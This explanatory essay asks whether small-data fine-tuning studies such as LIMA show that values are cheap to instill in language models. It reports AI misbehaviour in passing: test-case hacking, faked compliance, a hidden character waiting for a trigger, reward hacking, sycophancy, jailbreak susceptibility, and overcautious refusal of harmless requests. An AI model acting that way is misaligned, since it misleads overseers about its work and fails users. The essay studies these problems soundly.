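# Small-data alignment fine-tuning as evidence that values are cheap to instill

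## How a language model becomes an assistant, and the argument from small datasets

Small-data alignment fine-tuning turns a language model into a helpful, mostly polite and cautious assistant by training it on a small set of example exchanges, often about a thousand. It works well enough that some people treat it as evidence that human values are simple for an AI system to learn, since so few examples are needed. Others reply that the examples change only the model's surface behaviour, or that they select something the model learned in earlier training, which the developer had already paid for. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how developers build an assistant and which stages cost the most.

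### Pretraining and the base model

Developers begin by pretraining a neural network to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a document from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimizer adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. For example, in *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta AI trained models on text that was 82% web crawls. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

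Predicting text well requires a model to learn more than word order. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned the procedure for long multiplication. In another of the paper's examples, a model continues a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. To write a plausible next sentence, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants and what David might do about it. Pretraining therefore teaches a model a good deal about people, including what they approve of and what they resent.

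A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant is a base model. It continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story requests, about other characters. When asked the purpose of a list in some Python code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both are plausible continuations of a web page, since writing prompts often come in lists and questions about code appear in quizzes. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

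The model can therefore answer questions, but not reliably. A developer can improve this without any training by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, putting sample conversations before it, and letting the model write the assistant's next turn. An early version that Marks and colleagues describe used fourteen sample conversations. Because the assistant's replies in the samples are helpful, the most likely next reply is helpful too.

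### Two kinds of further training

Supervised fine-tuning makes that behaviour the default. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they would like to see, and train the model to make those responses more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, training lowers

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

averaged over the dataset, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the response. This is next-token prediction again, on a much narrower kind of text. People call it instruction tuning when the examples teach a model to follow requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project that Ouyang and colleagues report, and the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

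The next stage uses preference data, records of which of two responses a person (or another model) judged better. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score $r$, by lowering

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the assistant close to the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning; otherwise it can drift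 towards text that scores well only because the reward model is imperfect. Some newer methods train on the preference pairs directly and do without a separate reward model.

The contractors preferred the finished model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the whole process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. This is usually called elicitation, which means bringing out an ability or disposition that a model already has rather than teaching it a new one. The alignment researcher Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that reinforcement learning has become much more important since 2022, so training a current commercial assistant involves far more than a round of example responses.

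The small-data experiments leave most of this out. The best known is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which gave the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and no other training after pretraining. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of half a dozen novels. Pretraining had used about 1.4 trillion, or close to 1.9 million for every token of fine-tuning data. The model went through the examples fifteen times, so the gap in computing is narrower, but it is still more than 100,000 to one. Pretraining took about 21 days on 2,048 processors, or about a million processor-hours. At the same speed, the fine-tuning would take about eight processor-hours.

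### What counts as a value

For this argument, a value is a disposition to favour some outcomes or conduct that holds across topics and formats, even when acting on it requires giving something up. Much of the research uses a looser standard. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a model's values as the latent positions behind its answers to questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They infer these positions from the model's stance on each topic. To measure a stance, they sample several answers to each of many questions on the topic, use a second model to classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and average the results. A model whose answers mostly favour immigration then counts as having a pro-immigration value. This is a workable measure of what a model says, but it doesn't include situations in which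 the model would have to give something up.

A coding assistant that has to make a program pass its tests can identify rewriting the tests as something people consider cheating, and it can tell a user that it disapproves of cheating. Neither shows whether it will edit the test file an hour into a task it cannot solve, when doing so would make the failure disappear. Leike, for example, mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack test cases. Identifying what people value, professing to share those values, and acting on them when they conflict with another goal are different abilities, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

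Hardly anyone disputes that language models learn what humans value. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that models trained on so much human text have to grasp very early what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". The disagreement is over whether a model that understands these values will also care about them. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply to an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, Nate Soares (2023) complains that people often conflate the two. He writes that an AI's ability to work out what humans want was never in doubt, and that the hard part is whether it will care. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had misread them, because they had claimed that human values are easy for a model to learn, to internalize and to connect to its decisions.

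Marks and colleagues think it may be fraught to ascribe values to a language model itself, but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes. A definition of values in terms of conduct can leave that question open, because a user or an employer has to deal with the conduct either way. As for whose values are instilled, Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

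### What counts as cheap

"Cheap" has at least four meanings in these discussions. An alignment method can need few examples, few bits of information, little computation or little human work, and it can need little of one but a lot of another.

Jacob Hilton (2022), in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, expects the number of examples needed for a given task to fall over time, because larger models learn more from each one, especially after pretraining. He adds that once a model is capable enough to understand exactly what "be intent aligned" means (roughly, "try to do what we want"), the instruction contains very little information. A developer would only need to point to something the model already represents.

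A goal that takes few bits to specify may still take many examples to learn. Hilton notes that reinforcement learning from scratch takes tens or hundreds of millions of samples to play simple video games very well, although the aim of such a game can be stated in a sentence. A model may also fail to adopt a goal that is short to describe. A commenter on Hilton's post worried that a system clever enough to understand the instruction, but not yet aligned, may already have some other goal and could use its understanding to fake compliance.

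Fine-tuning can take little computing and still require a lot of human labour. Ouyang and colleagues put pretraining GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, or about 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining total. The project also needed a team of contractors, a screening test to select them, written instructions and a chat room for their questions. Hilton estimated in 2022 that this sort of training used thousands of hours of human feedback. Even a thousand examples can be slow to produce, and Zhou and colleagues call writing varied prompts and rich answers in one uniform style "laborious".

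Hilton points out that if alignment needs a great deal of data, developers will have to delegate the work and guard against careless or hostile contributors. With a small dataset, they could scrutinize every example and perhaps even involve the public in choosing which to include.

### The argument in five premises

The small-data argument runs from the success of small alignment datasets to the conclusion that values are cheap to instill. People seldom spell it out in full. It needs something like these five premises:

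1. A small dataset suffices to turn a base model into a broadly aligned assistant.
2. Nothing important was paid for elsewhere.
3. What the model learns from the examples is values, and not only style.
4. Abilities are not equally cheap.
5. What the examples instill lasts, and the result carries over to more capable systems.

The argument starts from the premise that small datasets suffice. A thousand examples might instead produce an assistant that is pleasant to talk to but careless about facts or easy to misuse, and we would then not know how much training the missing qualities require. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but the good behavior of today's commercial models does not show that small datasets suffice, because their developers gave them much more than a small set of examples.

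The second premise is about whether the thousand examples account for all the training needed to instill the values. The model may have already learned a disposition to be helpful and honest in pretraining, along with everything else it learned from human writing, so that the examples merely select it. Or the example responses may come from another model that somebody had already aligned at great expense. If either is true, the thousand examples are only the last part of what it took to produce the values. A developer who has to pay for pretraining anyway may not mind, since the last part is the only extra cost. Someone who wants to know whether human values are simple has learned much less, because a disposition that takes few examples to select may have taken a lot of training to produce.

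If the examples instead teach only style, the experiments show that a small dataset is enough to teach an assistant's manner, such as courteous openings, orderly answers and gentle refusals. Zhou and colleagues themselves propose that alignment may be as simple as learning the style or format in which to talk to users. On that reading, their result isn't evidence about how easily values can be instilled.

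The argument includes a premise about abilities because calling values "cheap" to instill implies a comparison. If a thousand examples could bring out mathematical reasoning or programming skill just as readily, their success would reflect how much a pretrained model already contains and would give no reason to think values are especially simple. The reassuring form of the conclusion also depends on this comparison. In his reply to Soares, Pope argued that because values are easy to learn, any natural increase in learning capacity produces an aligned AI before it produces one able to destroy civilization. That order requires values to be easier to learn than dangerous abilities, not just easy to learn.

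The last premise can fail in two ways. The new dispositions might wear off under further training, or give way when a user pushes against them or they become inconvenient during a long task. Small datasets would then produce good behaviour only for a while, and an estimate of the data and training required should include what it takes to maintain that behaviour. Or the dispositions might last in current models but be weak evidence about stronger ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only in aligning superhuman systems. Hilton warns against extrapolating short-term trends in the need for data too far when there are theoretical reasons to expect otherwise. He suggests that the need might grow because, as models take on harder and more specialized work, it may take more information to specify how people want them to behave.

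## The experiment with a thousand examples

In May 2023, developers were building assistants from very large instruction datasets and millions of human judgements. In the LIMA study, published that month, Zhou and colleagues tested how much of this data was necessary. They hypothesized that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. For this inference, they cite an earlier study of much smaller models, which Omer Levy, one of Zhou's co-authors, also co-wrote.

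Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, trained 7,680 versions of the language model T5 on between 32 and 2,048 examples of twelve tasks. Some tasks gave the model the possible answers, as a list of options or a passage to quote from. On these tasks, a few hundred extra examples often helped as much as billions of extra parameters. On questions that the model had to answer from memory, extra examples did almost nothing. Scores on the trivia set TriviaQA changed by less than two points between 32 and 2,048 examples, but roughly doubled when the researchers switched from the 250-million-parameter model to the 800-million one. When they deleted the options from multiple-choice questions, most of the benefit of extra examples disappeared. They explain that a model can learn a way of answering, such as eliminating unlikely options, from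 little data, but cannot recall a fact it never learned.

This supports the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. It gives weaker support to the claim that a small number of examples is enough, because where examples did teach something, scores were often still rising at 2,048 examples.

### How the researchers chose the examples

Three quarters of LIMA's training data came from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The researchers wrote another 200 prompts and answers themselves and took the remaining 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks.

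"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" takes its Stack Exchange examples from high-scoring questions, pairing each with its top answer if that answer scored at least 10. The researchers filtered out answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They selected Reddit examples by hand because users there tend to reward jokes over help. In wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer". The answers they wrote themselves kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of their own prompts were toxic or malicious, and they answered these with full or partial refusals that gave reasons.

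The count of a thousand examples leaves out a lot of human work. Volunteers had written, voted on and moderated the Stack Exchange and wikiHow material for years before anyone sampled it.

The researchers also picked by hand which version of the model to test, using 50 further prompts to choose one from between the fifth and tenth of fifteen passes through the data. They could not use the standard measure, how well the model predicts unseen text, because it got worse as the answers got better.

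### The comparison with other assistants

A second group of the authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. For each prompt, crowd workers saw one answer from LIMA and one from another assistant, and marked which was better or that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the answers, and it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

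LIMA also beat Alpaca 65B, which the researchers trained from the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by DaVinci003. This is the most informative comparison for the small-data argument because it is the only one that holds the base model fixed. The other assistants differed from LIMA in both base model and alignment training, so neither LIMA's win over DaVinci003 nor its losses to GPT-4 show how a thousand examples compare with human feedback on the same base model.

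Since the commercial assistants might have learned from millions of real user prompts, Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to other assistants' answers. They judged that 44 (88%) met the request and that 25 were excellent. Only seven of the 50 prompts were unlike anything in the training data, so they added 13 more. Across these 20 unfamiliar prompts, LIMA failed on four and gave excellent answers to nine. The failure rate was slightly higher (20% rather than 12%), but the sample is too small to conclude much from the difference.

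### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, the researchers trained smaller LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, on varied datasets and asked ChatGPT to grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Two thousand examples from Stack Exchange, which covers a wide range of questions, gave better results than two thousand from wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something, though the researchers acknowledge that the sites differ in other ways. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Grades stayed flat even when the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples grew sixteenfold.

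All the added examples came from one source, so the plateau is only weak evidence about the effect of adding new kinds of prompt. Also, none of the grading scale's six descriptions mentions accuracy, and the top grade differs from the one below mainly in requiring a clear layout with headings or lists. A model could therefore become more accurate with more data and get the same grade.

LIMA's thousand training examples were all single exchanges, and in six of ten live conversations the model failed to follow a request within the first three turns. The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, edited another twenty from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new version on all 1,030 examples, starting from the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test covered only ten conversations, but chance is unlikely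 to explain so large a drop in failures.

Thirty dialogues are also too few to teach a model conversation from nothing, so this result is some of the study's best evidence for elicitation. It also shows that the number of examples a model needs depends on how many kinds of behaviour a developer wants. LIMA was similarly unreliable when asked for a fixed structure, such as a summary in bullet points, until the researchers added six examples with formatting constraints. It could then write a marketing plan with specified sections, although the dataset contained no marketing plans. In both cases, the researchers had to notice the weakness before they could fix it with a handful of examples.

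### "Less is less for alignment"

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the study as misleading and objects to headline figures that combine wins with ties. A tie meant only that the crowd worker found neither answer significantly better, so it could hide a mild preference. The post separates wins from ties and estimates the results if every crowd worker had been forced to choose.

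| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other better | Estimated preference for LIMA without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The estimate assumes that the strength of preference follows a normal distribution and that people report a tie when it falls close to zero on either side. If LIMA wins a share $a$ of comparisons and loses a share $b$, the estimated preference for LIMA is

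$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)+\Phi^{-1}(1-b)}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For GPT-4, with $a = 0.18$ and $b = 0.57$, this gives 29%.

The objection is fair for the comparison with GPT-4, since more than half of the 43% consists of ties. It does not apply to the comparison with Alpaca, which LIMA wins two to one with ties excluded. A commenter also thought the critique was overstated, because GPT-4 was the best model available and competing with it at all was a hard test.

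The critic also complains that Zhou and colleagues reported no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU for general knowledge or TruthfulQA for common falsehoods. One commenter replied that MMLU measures ability, which alignment training was unlikely to improve. The critic agreed and said MMLU was only an example of using the standard test for whatever one wants to measure. Another commenter trusted human judgement more than most benchmarks, partly because test questions can leak into training data. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran several such tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024). Training on LIMA's examples raised the model's average score from 53.1% to 55.9%, so the examples did no harm to knowledge and reasoning.

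The safety test is harder to defend. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but nobody gave the same prompts to the other assistants, so there is nothing to compare that figure with. The authors had also written most of the test prompts themselves. The critic cites Schneier's law, a maxim from computer security that anyone can design a system they cannot break.

A more general complaint behind these is that an average preference is weak evidence of reliability. A chatbot that usually gives slightly better answers than another but abuses the user one time in ten would win most comparisons and still be the worse product. The critic adds that developers designed training with human feedback to make harmful output rarer, not to please users on a set of test prompts. That history is doubtful, since Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on people's preferences between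 outputs, but the point about averages does not depend on it. Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial assistants and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

How much this matters depends on what "aligned" means, as a commenter illustrated. If a model is "99.7% aligned" because 99.7% of its responses are good, it fails about once in 300 requests, which is intolerable where a single failure could be catastrophic. If the figure means a 99.7% chance that the model is safe on every input it will ever receive, the commenter would gladly accept those odds. LIMA's results are all of the first kind. They support the premise that a small dataset is enough to make an assistant usually helpful, but they provide little evidence that it is enough to make one behave well every time.

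The critic also thinks the hypothesis itself is probably false. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including harmful ones who behave well until something triggers them. A small set of good examples fits such a character as well as it fits an honest one, so fine-tuning cannot rule the character out. A commenter objected that the hypothesis never promised to eliminate bad responses. The critic conceded that Zhou and colleagues do not define when a model is "sufficiently" tuned, and that 80% safe responses might meet their standard. If the critic's argument is sound, it applies to supervised fine-tuning in general, because a million examples of good behaviour are just as consistent with a character who is waiting for a trigger that none of them contains.

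### Does careful selection matter?

Zhou and colleagues attributed LIMA's success to carefully chosen examples, with diverse prompts and excellent answers. Other researchers soon looked for ways to get the same benefit without the labour. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to score each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for accuracy and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 out of 5. In a small human study, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on this selection beat a model trained on the full set in 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64, so the bad examples had been doing harm. But among examples of similar quality, more still helped. When the researchers trained on random subsets of their selection, 9,000 examples beat 6,000 or 3,000 on all four test sets.

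Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, scored a pool of 300,000 examples for complexity and quality and skipped any that were too similar to those already chosen. Training on 3,000 selected examples matched the results of training on the whole pool. As they selected more, performance rose for a while and then declined. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 4.29 after training on LIMA's thousand hand-picked examples, 5.84 with 6,000 random examples from the pool and 6.46 with 6,000 selected ones. Part of the gap may come from the test, since MT-Bench uses conversations of several turns and LIMA's original dataset has none.

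Zhao and colleagues used a far cruder method, taking the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on these won 46.3% of comparisons with one trained on LIMA's set and lost 28.3%. The two models' answers were about equally long, so any bias GPT-4 has towards long answers is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the thousand responses to improve their style and detail. A model trained on the rewritten responses had a win rate of 6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answer quality, compared with 5% for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on 27,000 examples and 3 million preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, the best assistant of the time, had a win rate of 50%. The researchers did not test safety.

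Even the ranking of these datasets depends on the training settings. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA's examples with the longest Alpaca examples under sixteen combinations of settings. LIMA's set looked better under some settings and the Alpaca set looked better under others, though the Alpaca set was arguably ahead when both had the best settings. They also noticed that most studies with a thousand examples train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for only three passes over the data, while fifteen gave clearly better results. Many published results therefore probably understate what a thousand examples can do.

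### How few examples newer models need

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison, covering 1,070 models fine-tuned from twelve base models, most of them newer than LLaMA. For three of the base models, training on 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage in accuracy over training on 1,000 from the same datasets. LIMA's examples gave no substantial gains over the same number drawn at random from Alpaca or UltraChat, two sets of machine-written responses. The best predictor of success was the probability the base model already assigned to the training text, with more probable text giving larger improvements. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned.

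This result and those of Zhao and colleagues support LIMA's claim that a small number of examples is enough better than they support its emphasis on careful curation. A thousand ordinary examples seem to do about as well as a thousand hand-picked ones, at least when a capable assistant has written the ordinary ones. The evidence is limited to base models of around 7 billion parameters, and the benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions.

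Matching a finished commercial assistant has taken more than a thousand examples. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B on 30,000 synthetic examples of difficult requests. The result outperformed Meta's own assistant version, which was trained on over 10 million examples, on two widely used benchmarks of answer quality. The PiKa dataset is less than 1/300 the size of Meta's, but still thirty times the size of LIMA's. The figures are smaller when counted in bits. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), a 4,358-bit program is enough to raise a 32-billion-parameter base model to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems.

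*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives the most detailed counts for behaviour closer to values. In it, AI agents devised about 1,600 training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. The median training set had about 300 examples for social bias, between 430 and 470 for deception, sycophancy and power seeking, 1,000 for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and 2,800 for hallucination. Within each kind, the methods that scored best did not use more data than the others, but the methods differed in too many other ways to show that extra data would be useless. Correcting all ten kinds would take about 10,000 examples if each needed its median number and no example served two purposes.

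## Which assistant properties small datasets instill and which they leave weak

Datasets of LIMA's size reliably teach a model to respond in the manner of an assistant, but they do much less to improve its judgement about facts and about what a user intends. The automated researchers similarly needed more examples to correct some behaviours than others.

### Format, instructions and conversation

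Format and tone are the easiest properties to instill. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, produced both without training, by placing general instructions and three sample exchanges before the user's prompt. Each sample answer acknowledged the question, listed its points in detail and ended with a summary and a safety disclaimer. With this prompt, the base models Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the assistant versions that their developers had trained.

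Fine-tuning can teach format with few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama 3 models to answer school mathematics problems and multi-step factual questions in a fixed layout. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples.

A judge who compares answers can miss that difference. The same researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on a thousand mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics copy's in fewer than 1%. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, but preference scores like those in the LIMA study don't reliably show whether answers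 are correct.

Learning to follow instructions takes more data than learning a format. LIMA's six formatting examples fixed only one weakness. Raghavendra and colleagues tested models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They found that each tenfold increase in training examples multiplied the score by about the same factor, up to their largest training set of 15,000 examples.

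After training on the thirty added dialogues, LIMA did significantly better than the original model in seven of ten test conversations and tied in the other three, but its judgement was weaker than its fluency. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, it gave a story about ancient Egypt a title about alien visitors. When the user objected that the story contained no aliens, the model agreed but still defended the title.

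### Refusing openly harmful requests

LIMA, whose training data included 13 examples of refusals, responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%). It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts that had malicious intent, compared with 18 of the other 20. Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate (the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 85%), but four unsafe answers out of ten is a poor result for a product that anyone can use.

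Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how much extra refusal training helps. They mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general ones from the Alpaca dataset and fine-tuned three models, with similar results for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe responses and the researchers reviewed them. With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The models did no worse on standard tests of ability. A model can therefore learn to refuse openly harmful requests when safety examples make up less than 5% of an ordinary fine-tuning set.

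Adding more safety examples made the model too cautious with harmless requests. The researchers tested 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of them. If it had learned to refuse because of the harm a request could do, more examples should have made it better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

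Another of their experiments suggests that the models relied partly on how a request was worded. The researchers trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as commands to write a guide. Models trained on the questions obeyed harmful commands more often than models trained on the commands. Even the model trained without safety examples could often make the relevant judgement. It usually rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but wrote an argument for the claim when told to.

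Newer models get more from a thousand examples. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, fine-tuned models that already wrote out their reasoning before answering. Each training example contained a harmful request, reasoning about the relevant safety policy, and an answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 93.3%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell by three points. The thousand examples were drawn from about 41,000 requests, for which DeepSeek-R1 had written reasoning and answers that GPT-4o then graded.

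Overcaution remained, and it was worst in the weakest model. In *R1-ACT* (2025), a later comparison of thousand-example safety sets, the weakest of four models trained on the STAR-1 data complied with 34% of harmless requests, and the strongest, with 14 billion parameters, complied with 88%. Trained on a rival set of a thousand examples, the 14-billion-parameter model answered every harmless request but also gave unsafe responses to 63% of the harmful ones. Both sets were the same size, so the number of examples alone does not determine which requests a model refuses. Telling harmful requests from harmless ones seems to depend heavily on what the model could already understand.

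### Recognising implied harm

LIMA was more likely to respond unsafely when a user only implied a malicious purpose. In one test prompt, a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and planned to secretly slip something into its food in a way that would look natural. LIMA suggested a common medicine and explained how to give it. Only at the end did it mention that an animal control officer might help. The request reads like an ordinary pet care question, and a model has to notice that the user means to drug someone else's animal.

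LIMA did catch at least one problem of this kind. When a user asked how to get a colleague to leave his girlfriend, it replied that trying to break up a happy couple is unethical. Zhou and colleagues give no separate count for implied intent, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The more recent experiments show a similar gap for disguised harmful requests. After the STAR-1 training, Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model responded unsafely to 1% of the requests on a benchmark of plainly forbidden content, but to about 12% on a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *STAR-S* (2026) compares several safety-tuning methods and also finds that models trained on the STAR-1 examples do poorly against jailbreaks, although they seldom refuse harmless requests. Models trained with another method, RealSafe-R1, have the opposite weakness and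 refuse harmless requests too often.

All these tests use chat, so they don't measure how the same training affects a model carrying out a task with tools.

### Truthfulness and admitting ignorance

A model has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't in order to admit ignorance at the right moments. LIMA's examples were poorly suited to teaching this because they paired questions with good answers whether or not the base model knew the material.

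In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples are needed to predict when an assistant will be right. They left a 7-billion-parameter assistant's answers unchanged and trained an added component to estimate, before each answer, how likely it was to be correct. They scored these estimates by how well they separated correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. With 1,000 questions labelled by whether the model got them right, the score was 73.4. This was no better than the 73.6 they got by asking the model each question twenty times and measuring how often its answers agreed, which needs no training.

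The researchers then added an earlier stage, training the component to predict the model's agreement with itself on about 560,000 questions before using the thousand labels. The score rose to 84.4, close to the 86.2 from labelling all 560,000. A thousand labels can therefore be enough, but only after a stage that used about 11 million sampled answers. Two samples per question worked as well as twenty, which would cut the number to about 1.1 million. These samples are easier to collect than labels because no one has to check them against the truth. An accurate confidence score also doesn't establish honesty, since a model could have one and still give confident-sounding answers when the score is low.

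A model may fail to express uncertainty that it represents internally. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning for a specialist field, models still distinguish what they know from what they don't, but stop admitting ignorance. Resetting selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning restores much of the honest behaviour. Like the experiment by Ni and colleagues, this suggests that training elicits an ability the model already has, though eliciting honesty took more than a thousand good answers.

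### Resisting flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when they are wrong. A small dataset can increase it even when no example contains an error. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT in a warmer tone without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five existing assistants on the rewritten conversations.

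The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the increase was 11 points. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. To check that fine-tuning itself had not caused the extra errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better.

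This result weakens one advantage of small datasets, that developers can check every example. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, and a reader could approve each one as friendly and accurate without foreseeing the effect of training on the whole set. The result also makes tone harder to treat as a harmless surface property, because in human writing a warm tone often goes with avoiding disagreement.

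Ordinary assistant training does not reliably remove sycophancy either. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, trained on far larger datasets than LIMA's, at each stage of training. The base models already agreed with users' stated opinions about 72% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raised that to 80–92%. On a test of advice about personal problems, sycophantic responses rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. Fine-tuning did make the models less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but they still did so more than half the time.

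Researchers disagree about which later stage matters. Yang and colleagues found that training on preference data increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that it increased sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, a model both studies tested, from 12% to 32% on a test of whether users could talk it out of correct answers. Yang and colleagues' test applied more pressure, with several rounds of rebuttal and citations, and the model was already giving way in about 60% of cases before the preference stage. Both studies found a slight decrease in Tülu 3.

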